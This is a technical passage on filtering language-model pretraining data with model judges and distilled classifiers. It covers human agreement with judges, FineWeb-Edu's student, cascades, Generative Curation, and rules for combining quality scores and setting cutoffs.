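JQL, by Ali and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of model and human scores for educational value. It used 511 English pages that Hugging Face's judge had already scored for FineWeb-Edu, with 100 pages at each score from 0 to 4 and the only 11 that scored 5. Each page got independent ratings from three of fifteen annotators, who used the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their instructions. In a pilot, some annotators had misunderstood the task despite these instructions, so the team held a training session before the main round. The final human score was the majority rating, or the average if all three differed.

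At least two of the three annotators gave the same score for 78.5% of the pages. Ali and colleagues call this a high level of agreement, but if three people chose at random among six scores, at least two would match 44% of the time. For 14% of the pages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. On a scale from 0 to 5, ratings that far apart always fall on opposite sides of Hugging Face's cutoff of 3, so trained annotators using the same rubric disagreed about whether its filter should keep these pages. The team read the pages with the widest gaps and found their educational value highly subjective.

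According to Ali and colleagues, the annotators worked in the same lab, some had co-written the study, and nearly all had degrees in computer science or a related field. People with other backgrounds, such as schoolteachers, might have rated the pages differently.

Twelve judges then scored translations of the pages into 35 languages, using the same prompt. The team compared the judges' scores with the human scores using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the pages. It is 1 if two raters rank every page alike and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The last column gives the range over the 13 languages that the team examined most closely.

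| Judge | Average correlation with people, 35 languages | Lowest and highest of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.699 | 0.678–0.721 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.684 | 0.677–0.696 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.682 | 0.659–0.695 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.680 | 0.662–0.715 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.619–0.674 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.645 | 0.624–0.661 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.640 | 0.609–0.662 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.630 | 0.612–0.651 |
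| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.626 | 0.601–0.650 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.617 | 0.582–0.654 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.588 | 0.564–0.617 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.462 | 0.399–0.597 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.70 would put about three of every four pairs of pages in the same order as the people did. The weakest judge would do so for about two of every three pairs. With only 511 pages, the differences among the top four judges could be due to chance.

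Model size explains little of this ranking. Gemma-2-9B did better than the 27B version, and Qwen-2.5-7B came within 0.01 of Qwen-2.5-72B. However, the smallest model was clearly the worst, and a substantial share of its answers were not valid scores.

A random sample of web pages would probably give lower correlations. The team chose similar numbers of pages at most score levels, but a random sample would contain mostly low-scoring pages, and pages of similar quality are harder to rank.

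Aynetdinov and colleagues instead chose the judge for their German filters by comparing Llama-3.3-70B with Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B on five benchmarks, mostly in German. The benchmarks cover knowledge, math, following instructions and answering questions about a text. Llama averaged 71.1, against 58.0 and 58.4 for the others. Without one question-answering test, its lead shrinks from about 13 points to 8.5. The team also preferred the distribution of the scores Llama gave.

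None of those benchmarks tests how well a model rates pages. JQL did test this, and on its German translations Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.689 and Gemma-3-27B 0.678, which is practically a tie. General ability in a language is therefore a poor substitute for testing a judge on the rating task itself. JQL did not test the third candidate, Qwen3-32B.

Educational value may also be easier to judge than other criteria. Haldar and Hockenmaier had their judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria and compared the ratings with those of experts. Agreement with the experts was highest for factual consistency, with an alpha of 0.73. On fluency, which covers grammar and style, agreement with people was very low and sometimes negative, and the judges barely agreed with their own repeated ratings. The experts reached 0.59 with one another on fluency, so people could judge it with some consistency.

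The summaries may partly explain this result. If nearly all of them were fluent, there was little variation to detect, which makes measures that correct for chance erratic. Web text contains far worse grammar, which should be easier for a judge to spot. Models can also misjudge coherence. In an example from *MTQ-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 underrate a coherent English passage, though one example cannot show how common such errors are.

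### Agreement between judges

The three judges that Ali and colleagues selected, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-3.1-24B, ranked pages similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but differed in how high they scored them. Gemma tended to score pages about one point higher than people did, so it was among the worst judges at predicting the exact human score, even though it was the best at ranking. At a cutoff of 3, Gemma would keep the most text and Mistral the least.

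This also limits the Romanian comparison. A judge that ranks every text correctly but scores each one a point too high would have an error of 1.00, worse than Gemma-3-12B's, although a different cutoff would correct for the high scores.

The judges agreed with each other more closely than any of them agreed with people. The two sets of figures come from different pages, so the gap is only approximate. Part of the gap may come from noise in the human scores, which are based on three ratings per page. The judges may also share preferences that people don't have, because their developers train them on similar text in similar ways.

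Shared preferences matter most where a model supplies the correct answers. Idahl and colleagues tested their propella-1 models on 3,000 documents, using labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the reference. They combined three measures into an overall score:

overall = 11/17 × average quadratic weighted kappa + 1/17 × F1 + 5/17 × average overlap

The kappa is used for the graded properties, F1 is used for the personal data label, and overlap is used for the properties that allow several labels. Overlap is the number of labels both models chose divided by the number that either chose. If one model calls the faucet post "instructional" and the other calls it "instructional" and "procedural", the overlap is 1/2.

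The largest propella-1 model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and of much larger open models that had the full rubric in their prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.737 and the 0.6-billion version 0.729. That gap of 0.008 is only slightly larger than the 0.006 change from running the 1.7-billion version at lower numerical precision.

The overall score of 0.779 combines measures with different scales, so it does not mean that 78% of labels are right. A strong result on an easy property, such as length, can also offset a weak one on a hard property. More importantly, propella-1 was trained on labels from several leading commercial models, so it may have learned tendencies that Gemini 3 Pro shares. That would give it an advantage over models without that training.

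Suppose people would call 100 of 1,000 pages educational, and two models each miss 30 of them. If both miss the same 30, perhaps because both score chatty tutorials too low, they agree on every page, and only human ratings would reveal the mistake. If each misses 30 at random, they will disagree on about 42 pages, so the developer can tell from comparing them that some scores are wrong.

Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that propella-1 and the reference may share systematic biases, and that high agreement could hide errors a human evaluation would find. They add that language models tend to favor text that resembles their own output, and that the test may contain too few documents per language to detect differences in reliability.

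### The same score in other languages

JQL's correlations hardly changed from one language to another for most judges. The instructions and answers were both in English, so the judges had to understand the other language but not write it.

However, the test pages were machine translations of the 511 English pages, and the human scores came from people who had read the originals. DeepL translated the pages into 22 of the languages and GPT-4o into the other 13, and native speakers checked translation quality in six. The results therefore show that judges can still rank English web pages after translation. A page originally written in Finnish or Bulgarian may cover local topics, follow different writing conventions or refer to a different school system, and JQL did not have people rate such pages.

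Equal correlations also don't prove that a score means the same thing in every language. A judge could rank pages equally well in German and Finnish while giving every Finnish page one point less, and Spearman correlation would not show the difference. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied consistency across languages more directly, testing five models on five tasks in 25 languages. They found an average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor training on more languages directly improved consistency. Their tasks did not include rating web pages for training, so a filter may be more or less consistent.

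Idahl and colleagues labeled pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish that had all passed through the same basic pipeline. The languages differed most in commercial bias and information density. The team thinks these differences probably reflect what people publish in each language, and it recommends language-specific thresholds. But a judge that was stricter in some languages than in others would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require human ratings in each language.

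The student classifiers that Ali and colleagues trained on their judges' scores also did well in most of the 35 languages. They were noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the model that turned pages into numbers was trained on little text in those languages. They did about as well in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which they weren't trained on, as in the European languages, though this test again used translated pages. In training tests in 13 languages, the stricter of two student-based filters kept 16% less text than hand-written rules did, and the models trained on the text it kept had final benchmark results that were 7% better.

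### Bunched scores and halo effects

Judges rarely use the whole scale. Hugging Face's judge gave a 5 to only 11 of about 450,000 pages, partly because the rubric reserves that score for outstanding material for children. The top score is therefore almost useless for filtering by educational value. In the German project, by contrast, the student model trained on the judge's scores gave 61% of pages the top score of 3 for coherence, so coherence scores can't be used to rank most pages against each other.

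Averaging several runs can separate some pages that would otherwise share a score. For example, a page that scores 2, 3 and 3 ranks above one that scores 2, 2 and 3. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe an earlier method that uses this variation deliberately. It samples 20 scores from GPT-4 and weights them by their probabilities, so it needs 20 times as many answers as scoring once.

Scores for different criteria can also rise and fall together. In psychology, a halo effect occurs when one impression of a person or object influences other judgments about it. Similarly, a model that gives the faucet post a low score for its jokes may also lower its score for the accuracy of the repair steps. A halo effect could explain part of the strong correlations among Peng and colleagues' 14 scores.

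The German prompt could produce a halo effect because it asks for coherence and information value scores in the same answer, after a single justification of up to 100 words that covers both. Even without a halo effect, a judge would give related scores because the definitions overlap. Advertising lowers both scores, and one definition asks for "well-argued" ideas while the other asks for "well-reasoned" content.

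The German filters overlap far more than chance would explain. If coherence, information value and educational quality were unrelated, about 1.6 million pages would have passed all three, but 24.5 million did. The halo effect within a single answer can't explain all of the overlap, because educational quality had its own prompt. Pages that are good in one way may also be good in others. A developer could test for a halo effect by adding spelling mistakes to a sound explanation and checking whether its information value score falls.

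### When a one-point error matters

Most scoring errors don't change which pages a filter keeps. Suppose a perfect judge would give 1,000 pages the scores in the table below, and the filter keeps every page that scores at least 3. A second judge makes scattered errors, scoring a tenth of the pages at each level one point too high and another tenth one point too low, except that a 0 can't go lower. A third judge scores every page one point too high.

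| Correct score | Pages | Kept with correct scores | Kept with scattered errors | Kept with one point added to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 122 | 400 |

The second judge gives 185 pages the wrong score, but the filter's decision changes for only 38 of them. The filter wrongly keeps 30 pages that deserve a 2 and wrongly removes 8 that deserve a 3. Its decisions are right for 96% of all pages, but a quarter of the pages it keeps should have been removed, because far more pages deserve a 2 than a 3.

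The third judge ranks the pages perfectly, but its filter keeps four times as much text as it should. The developer can correct this by raising the cutoff to 4, which selects the original 100 pages. No cutoff can correct the second judge's errors, because a page that wrongly got a 3 has the same score as a page that should have got a 3. Averaging several runs would help if those errors vary from run to run, but it can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

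## Copying the judge's scores into a small, fast classifier

Averaging repeated scores makes a judge more consistent, but developers usually can't afford to have it score every page even once. Idahl and colleagues designed their propella-1 models to be cheap to run. In their tests, the 4-billion-parameter model labeled 27 documents per second on one H100 graphics processor, or a million in 10.3 hours. On a single A100, an older processor, a million documents took 27.0 hours. Processor time per document was nearly the same in a much larger run, where 3,936 A100s labeled about 500 million web documents in roughly 3.5 hours, or 27.6 processor-hours per million.

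Even this takes a lot of compute for a whole corpus. Documents in the copy of FineWeb that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used average about 700 tokens, so the full 15 trillion tokens would be about 21 billion documents. Propella-1 would need about 220,000 H100 hours to label them, whereas Hugging Face's student took 6,000. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter judge would need nearly 4 million hours, more than 600 times as many as the student. That estimate is rough, but the student would still use far less compute if it were several times too high.

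Shrinking the generative model reduces its running time less than proportionally. At the same numerical precision, the 4-billion-parameter propella-1 model takes 12.4 hours per million documents and the 0.6-billion-parameter version takes 7.0, so a model 85% smaller takes 44% less time.

Running the student takes most of the compute, and labeling the sample with the judge takes little by comparison. By the same rough rule, a 70-billion-parameter judge would take about 90 hours to score 500,000 pages, or somewhat more because it also writes justifications.

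### Inside the FineWeb-Edu student

Hugging Face built its student in five steps:

1. It set aside about 45,000 of the judged pages for validation and used 450,000 for training.
2. An existing model, Snowflake-arctic-embed, turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pages with similar content. The model takes in at most 512 tokens, or about 380 English words, and ignores the rest of the page.
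3. A regression head, the only part that Hugging Face trained, learned to turn the embedding into a single decimal number, such as 2.7. Training went through the labeled pages 20 times.
4. Hugging Face kept the version of the student with the highest F1 on the validation pages.
5. It rounded the outputs to whole numbers before applying the cutoff of 3, so in effect the cutoff on the student's raw output was 2.5.

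The reported F1 of 82% comes from the same validation pages that Hugging Face used to choose which version of the student to use. This tends to inflate the score, though probably only slightly with so many pages. The F1 of 68% for kept pages alone is more informative, and the counts on the student's model card explain it. The judge would keep 76% of the pages the student keeps, and the student finds only 62% of the pages the judge would keep. The student is also a little stricter, keeping 7.5% of pages where the judge would keep 9.3%.

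Training takes little compute when the embedding model is left unchanged. A developer can also store the embeddings and train a new head for each new criterion without embedding the corpus again. But the head can only use distinctions that the embeddings already contain. Developers train most embedding models for search, where the main task is to match texts on the same subject, so a page's topic may be easier to recover than the quality of its explanations. This is one reason a student may give high scores for topic or style instead of quality.

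The same raw output may also mean different things for different kinds of text. Marin, an open project to train language models, therefore sets separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Its scorer sorts documents into five quality bands, ranking code only against other code.

### Rare scores and long pages

A regression head normally learns by minimizing the average squared gap between its output and the judge's score. When it can't distinguish the pages in a group, it minimizes that error by giving them all the group's average score. Suppose the judge scored 18 such pages 2 and two others 4. The average is 2.2, so the head gives all 20 a 2 after rounding, and the filter removes the two better pages along with the rest. More than a quarter of the group would need a 4 from the judge before any of the pages passed.

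High scores are rare, so this averaging pulls them down more often than it pushes low scores up. According to the model card, the student reproduced 84% of the judge's 1s, the most common score, but 50% of its 3s, 35% of its 4s and almost none of its 5s. With a cutoff of 3, 87% of the 4s still passed, because most of the missed 4s became 3s, but only 55% of the 3s passed. A cutoff of 4 would remove most of the pages that the judge scored 4 or higher.

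One remedy is to train on a more even mix of good and bad examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small models for phones and laptops, describes a classifier trained on balanced sets of good and bad pages. Before using a candidate set of examples, its developers added the set to the last steps of training a nearly finished language model and checked whether the model improved. This takes far less compute than training a new model for every test. However, a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad pages will overestimate how common good pages are, so it will keep too many pages of ordinary web text unless the developer raises the threshold.

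Long pages cause a different kind of error, because the FineWeb-Edu student scores only the part that fits in its input. For the 700-word faucet post from the earlier example, the input would end just past the middle, around the ad for washers. The jokes and the tool list would count towards the score, but the later repair steps would not. For a report of 20,000 tokens, the student would use less than 3% of the text. If the report opens with a table of contents or a legal notice, the score would be based mostly on that.

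Truncation also makes training harder. When the judge has read more of a page than the student can, part of the judge's score depends on text the student never receives, and that part acts as noise in training. Errors on long documents also matter more, because one wrong decision about a 20,000-token report wrongly keeps or discards as much text as wrong decisions about 28 average pages. Scoring a long document in pieces lets the student cover all of it, but the compute required then grows with the document's length.

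### Cheaper and richer alternatives

Of the common student models, fastText needs the least computing power. It represents a page by averaging lists of numbers for its words and, optionally, short word sequences. A simple classifier then scores the average. FastText runs quickly on ordinary processors, but it almost ignores sentence order. Shuffling the six steps of the faucet repair would make them useless but hardly change the score.

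Encoder models, such as BERT, take word order into account. They process the whole input in one pass and output numbers, while a generative model writes its answer token by token. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) compared the two on a related task, separating a page's main text from its menus and ads. Their encoder, with 210 million parameters, nearly matched the quality of Dripper, a generative model with 600 million, and processed 20 times as many pages per second. They estimated that cleaning a billion pages would cost $7,900 with the encoder and $159,000 with Dripper. The encoder is their own product, and its smaller size accounts for some of the gap.

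Idahl and colleagues chose small generative models anyway. One model returns all 18 labels in a single answer, so the team did not have to train a classifier for each property, and it can process far longer documents than the encoder in FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Training took a few hours per model on four H100s. Running the models takes more compute than training them, and most of the running time goes to processing the documents rather than writing the short answers.

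Some evidence from another field suggests that a small generative model can match a large one on a narrow task. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha report that a model with 2 billion effective parameters, trained to detect violations of one Airbnb pricing policy, matched the quality of leading commercial models at about a hundredth of the cost. Judging web pages of every kind for educational value is a much broader task, so the result may not carry over.

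#### Deciding about whole groups of pages

TBDFiltering, the method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, has no student. It assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores, and it works in three stages:

1. The team cut long documents into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, dropped pieces shorter than 50 tokens and turned the rest into embeddings.
2. Software joined each piece to its most similar neighbor to form small groups, then joined each group to its nearest group, and so on for five rounds. The result is a tree with large, mixed groups near the top and small, similar ones near the bottom.
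3. Starting at the top, the judge scored up to 100 pieces from a group to settle the fate of the whole group. If the average was neither clearly high nor clearly low, the method moved down to the smaller groups inside it and repeated the test.

The judge therefore mostly scores pieces from mixed groups, and it scored less than 10% of all pieces. When the team sampled groups from each level of the tree, scores varied less within a group than across the corpus, and least near the bottom, which gives the method's assumption some support. But the method will probably discard a good page in a bad group. If the faucet post is grouped with hundreds of advertisements for plumbers, it is discarded with them, even if the judge never scored it.

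The team proved a limit on how bad such mistakes can get on average. Put quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *N* be the number of pieces sampled per group and *K* the number of groups that get a final verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average quality of discarded text ≤ α + √(ln(1.3*K*/δ) / *N*),

where α is the average below which the method discards a group. In practice this guarantee is weak. For 1,000 groups, 100 samples each and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.32. With α at 0.2, the setting for the GENERAL prompt, the limit is 0.52, or 2.6 points out of 5, not far below the 3 that a group needs to be kept. The real average is probably much lower, since proofs of this kind assume the worst case. The team itself used a less cautious statistical test in its experiments.

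One of the three corpora, C4, has 394 million pieces, so judging up to ten percent of them could take 39 million judgments, almost 80 times as many as Hugging Face collected for FineWeb-Edu. In training tests, the method beat FineWeb-Edu's student for two smaller models and tied with it for the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because the two filters learned from different judges.

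#### Putting models in sequence

A cascade runs a fast model on every page and a better, slower one only on the pages that remain. Suppose the first model uses 1 unit of compute per page and removes 80% of pages, and the second uses 20 units per page. Running them in sequence uses 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per page on average, a quarter of what the second model would use alone. Some screens for dangerous knowledge are cascades with a keyword list as the first stage.

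Later stages of a cascade can't recover a page that an earlier one removed. If each of three stages removes 5% of the good pages that reach it, the cascade loses 14% of the good pages it started with.

A cascade can also sort pages instead of removing them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection trained three light classifiers to recognize mathematics, code and other technical subjects, then repeatedly retrained them on pages where they disagreed with judge models. This concentrates the judges' labels where the classifiers are weakest. Reflection checked the subjects in a fixed order and assigned each document to the first one whose classifier scored it above a threshold. A page on the mathematics of a sorting algorithm could therefore be filed under mathematics even if its code score was higher.

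### Generative Curation

The most ambitious use of a cascade so far appears in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026). Ordinary pipelines use rules to extract text from a page's HTML and then filter the result. In Liang's pipeline, a language model handles both steps. It gets the raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, and either turns the page into training text or discards it. For the faucet post, a suitable specification would let the model keep the repair steps and leave out the ad.

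From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, Generative Curation produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Yield matters because strict filters can leave too little text to train on. Su and colleagues point out that filtering as strictly as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do is a problem for long training runs, such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. But a high yield can also result from a lenient filter. DCLM's classifier kept a tenth of the documents it scored, so keeping all of them would have given roughly ten times as much text, if their lengths were similar. Generative Curation's yield was higher than that, which suggests that it also recovered text that DCLM's pipeline lost before its classifier ran.

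Models trained on the new data, including the extra text, predicted test text better than models trained on either older dataset. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured them in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a test text. Better predictions mean fewer bits. On two sets of tests, the models trained on the new data needed up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte. A reduction of 12.9% would take a model from 0.80 bits per byte to about 0.70.

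Running a large model on the HTML of every web page would cost too much, so Liang trained a cascade of three smaller models to imitate it. The cascade consists of a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT encoder with 68 million. Its decisions to keep or discard a page match the large model's 94.6% of the time. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, an open dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, slightly more than FineWeb.

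Whether 94.6% agreement is good depends on how many pages the large model keeps. FineWeb-Edu's student agrees with its judge on 94.7% of decisions at the cutoff of 3, yet it misses 38% of the pages the judge would keep. Generative Curation keeps far more text, so chance agreement is probably lower and its 94.6% more impressive, but we would need its precision and recall to be sure. The figure also measures only filtering, not how well the cascade extracts text.

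Surprisingly, the classifier did better than the judge it copied. For the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, data from the cascade lowered the best observed bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1%.

### How errors combine, and how a copy can beat its judge

One would expect a copy to be worse than the original, because its own mistakes come on top of the judge's. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of decisions to keep or remove a page, and the student copies 90% of the judge's decisions. If the two kinds of error are independent, 1,000 pages divide like this:

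| | Student copies the judge | Student decides differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Judge is wrong | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The student is right on 78% of pages, seven percentage points below the judge. It copies a correct decision from the judge on 765 pages and disagrees with a wrong one on 15.

Precision among kept pages can fall by more than those seven points. If 100 of the 1,000 pages deserve keeping and the error rates are the same for good and bad pages, the judge keeps 85 good pages and 135 bad ones, a precision of 39%. The student keeps 78 good pages and 198 bad ones, a precision of 28%. Real students often remove too much instead, as FineWeb-Edu's does.

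The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The student would be right on 75% of pages if it disagreed with the judge only where the judge was right, and on 95% if it disagreed only where the judge was wrong. The student is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge is wrong on more than half of the pages where they disagree.

Whether that happens depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Imagine 100 very similar spam pages, of which the judge keeps 15 because its answers vary randomly. A student that can't tell the pages apart learns the majority label and removes all 100. It agrees with the judge on only 85 of them but is right about every one. The averaging that makes a student miss rare high scores can therefore also remove noise from the judge's labels. Agreement can also understate a student's accuracy on difficult pages, because students tend to disagree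 with the judge on borderline cases, where the judge is more often wrong. However, the student may do no better than chance on those pages.

Noise removal could explain part of the cascade's advantage in Generative Curation, but probably not all of it. The cascade changed only 5.4% of the large model's decisions, so its overall accuracy can be at most 5.4 percentage points higher. The cascade may also help because it needs less compute, so it can process more pages and supply more varied text, which means less repetition in training. It may also extract text more faithfully, since a large model that rewrites a page can drop or alter sentences. A developer could separate these effects by training models on equal amounts of text from both systems, using the same extraction for each, and having people judge a sample of the pages where the two systems disagree.

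But the student also copies mistakes that the judge makes every time. If the judge rejects all chatty tutorials, the student will learn to reject them too, and the better it copies the judge, the fewer of them it will keep.

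## Combining criteria and choosing the cutoff

A page may get several scores, but the filter has to reach one decision about it. The rule that combines the scores affects which pages survive. Suppose a filter has room for only one of these three pages, each scored from 0 to 5:

| Page | Writing | Knowledge | Freedom from ads | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
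| Faucet post | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Badly scanned chemistry lecture | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Bland company history | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

The company history ranks first if the filter uses each page's lowest score, and the lecture ranks first if it uses the average or highest score. If writing counts for half the total and the other criteria for a quarter each, the faucet post ranks first with 3.5, while the other two pages each get 3.0.

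Liang's Generative Curation uses one model to apply a single written specification, so it has no scores to combine. The model still has to weigh a page's strengths against its faults.

### A minimum for every criterion

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens built at the Chinese company Meituan. GPT-4o scored 500,000 documents on nine criteria, and a student model with 300 million parameters learned to reproduce the scores. The filter then removed every document that fell below the threshold for any of writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This cut the corpus by 32%, from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

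A rule that requires documents to pass every criterion can remove far more text than any single criterion would. If each of four criteria keeps 90% of documents and failures are independent, only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of documents pass all four, compared with 90% if the same documents fail every criterion.

Most real filters fall between these figures, because well-written pages also tend to be coherent. The scores for writing, coherence and completeness have pairwise correlations of 0.56 to 0.69, although Li and colleagues describe their criteria as highly independent. If four scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.6, about 76% of documents would pass the filter.

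Errors accumulate in the same way. If each criterion wrongly rejects 5% of good documents, and these errors are independent, the filter loses 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of them. In return, it lets through few bad documents. The table assumes that each criterion also catches half of the bad ones, again independently:

| Rule | Good documents lost | Bad documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Use one criterion only | 5% | 50% |
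| Remove a document that fails any of the four | 19% | 94% |
| Remove a document that fails at least two | 1.4% | 69% |

Under these assumptions, allowing one failure is better on both counts than using a single criterion. A developer might still want to remove any text that fails the safety criterion, even if it passes all the others.

In CuraWeb, the strict filter also lowered the average scores for criteria it didn't use. Knowledge fell from 0.68 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and educational value from 1.11 to 0.89. Writing and knowledge scores have a correlation of 0.52, so removing badly written pages should have raised the average for knowledge. Document length may explain part of the drop. In samples taken before and after the filter, the surviving documents were about a fifth shorter, and a long document has more room for both information and mistakes.

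After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues added up each document's scores for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and removed documents with a total of 1 or less. Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for low scores on the others, so the faucet post could pass on practical helpfulness alone. This content filter raised the average knowledge score to 0.94.

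### The highest of several scores

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues wanted to lose fewer good documents, so they let a high rating from any one of three classifiers give a document a high score. They divided each classifier's ranking into 20 bins of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19, and used a document's highest bin number as its final score. This could help the faucet post, because one of the three was DCLM's classifier, which was trained on posts that explain things simply.

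If the three classifiers' rankings were unrelated, about 14% of documents (1 − 0.95³) would get the top score, compared with 5% if the rankings were identical. In the finished corpus, 12.6% of tokens are in documents with the top score. This suggests that the classifiers often disagree about the best pages, though the comparison is rough because documents differ in length.

The team then used training tests to set the boundaries between quality tiers. For each bin, it took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and trained it on another 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that bin. The team grouped the 20 bins into five tiers based on average results on nine tasks. Only bin 19 became "high", bin 18 became "medium-high", and bins 12 to 17 became "medium".

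The combined classifier rated 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9 to 14% for its three components. Models trained on its selection averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, and those trained on the components' selections averaged 58.0 to 58.4. Part of this gain may come from less repetition, because every model was trained on a trillion tokens, so the smaller selections were probably repeated more often. Su and colleagues tried only one way of combining the classifiers.

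Taking the highest score keeps more bad documents, because a document passes if any one classifier wrongly accepts it. If each of three classifiers wrongly accepts 5% of bad documents, and their errors are independent, the combination accepts about 14%.

To look for such pages, Idahl and colleagues used propella-1 to label 10,000 documents from each Nemotron-CC tier. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still included heavily promotional pages, pure marketing, thin text and incomplete documents. None of the three classifiers was trained specifically to detect these faults. The labels came from a model, so some of the flagged pages may not have these faults.

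Su and colleagues also exempted high-scoring text from the hand-written rules, which would have removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's student rated as high quality. Compared with applying the rules to all text, the exemption raised the score on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, from 54.1 to 57.5. The average on the other benchmarks hardly changed.

### Averages and learned weights

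*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of combining scores, all on SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Each document had 25 scores: 11 simple text statistics, such as word count; three measures of similarity to books, Wikipedia or mathematical text; and 11 ratings from student models. The team trained four of the student models itself, to rate professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and the others included FineWeb-Edu's and the four from QuRating.

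Each method selected 30 billion tokens, which were used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each model was scored by its average accuracy on eight benchmarks, which was 43.78% for random selection.

| Scores used | Best single score tested | Pass on every score | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuRating's four | 46.16 | 44.31 | not tested | not tested |
| The team's own four | 45.89 | 45.17 | 44.13 | 46.35 |
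| All 25 | 46.16 | not tested | 44.65 | 47.01 |

In both sets of four criteria, the simple combinations did worse than each criterion alone, possibly because requiring a page to pass every criterion favors pages that are merely acceptable. Thirty billion tokens is about 5% of SlimPajama, so filtering on a single criterion can keep just the top 5%. If four independent criteria are combined, the cutoff for each has to be loosened to the top 47% to keep 5% overall. Zhuang and colleagues offer the related explanation that one low score excludes a page even if its other scores are high. They attribute the poor results of plain averages to weighting every score equally.

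Their own method, Meta-rater, learns how much each score should count. A document *x* gets the total

Q(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + … + w₂₅Q₂₅(x),

where each *Q* with a number is one of the scores and each *w* is its weight. The team found the weights in four steps:

1. It drew a random set of weights, ranked the documents by their totals and trained a small proxy model on the top ones.
2. It measured the proxy model's loss, or how badly the model predicted a separate set of texts.
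3. It repeated this for 256 sets of weights and fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
4. It used the regression to predict the loss for many more sets of weights, then averaged the best ones.

The proxy models used in the search took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scoring the corpus took about 1.4 times as much compute as training that model, although other projects can reuse the scores.

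The learned weights beat the best single criterion by 0.85 points. They also beat random selection with twice as many tokens, which scored 45.70. The gains over random selection were 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points at 7.2 billion. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test selection by a single criterion at these sizes, so the evidence for combining scores comes mainly from the smallest model.

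Equal weights would be 4% each, and 22 of the 25 learned weights lie between 3.7 and 5.6%. Only cleanliness (1.2%), average word length (0.7%) and writing style (0.05%) are much lower. The learned formula is therefore close to a plain average of 22 scores, so it is puzzling that it did 2.4 points better than the plain average of all 25. Perhaps most of the gap comes from the three scores with low weights, which count equally in the plain average, or from a difference in how the two methods scaled the scores. Some of it could also be chance.

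A criterion with a low weight may still be useful, because other scores may already carry the same information. Selecting by writing style alone, for example, beat random selection by 2 points. Scale matters too, because with the same weight, a score that ranges from 0 to 5 affects the total more than one that ranges from 0 to 1.

### Different cutoffs for different text

A single cutoff is fair only if a score means the same thing for every kind of text. For example, one of DeepMind's standard hand-written rules removes documents whose share of alphabetic text is below 0.8, which is reasonable for prose but not for pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered this limit to 0.26, relaxed two other rules and dropped five. They also exempted documents on mathematics, science and code from the rules and sent them straight to the model filter.

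The revised rules kept 87% of documents, whereas the standard rules would have kept 33%. Even after the model filter, CuraWeb had nearly twice as many documents as the standard rules alone would have kept. According to Li and colleagues, the extra text did not lower benchmark results.

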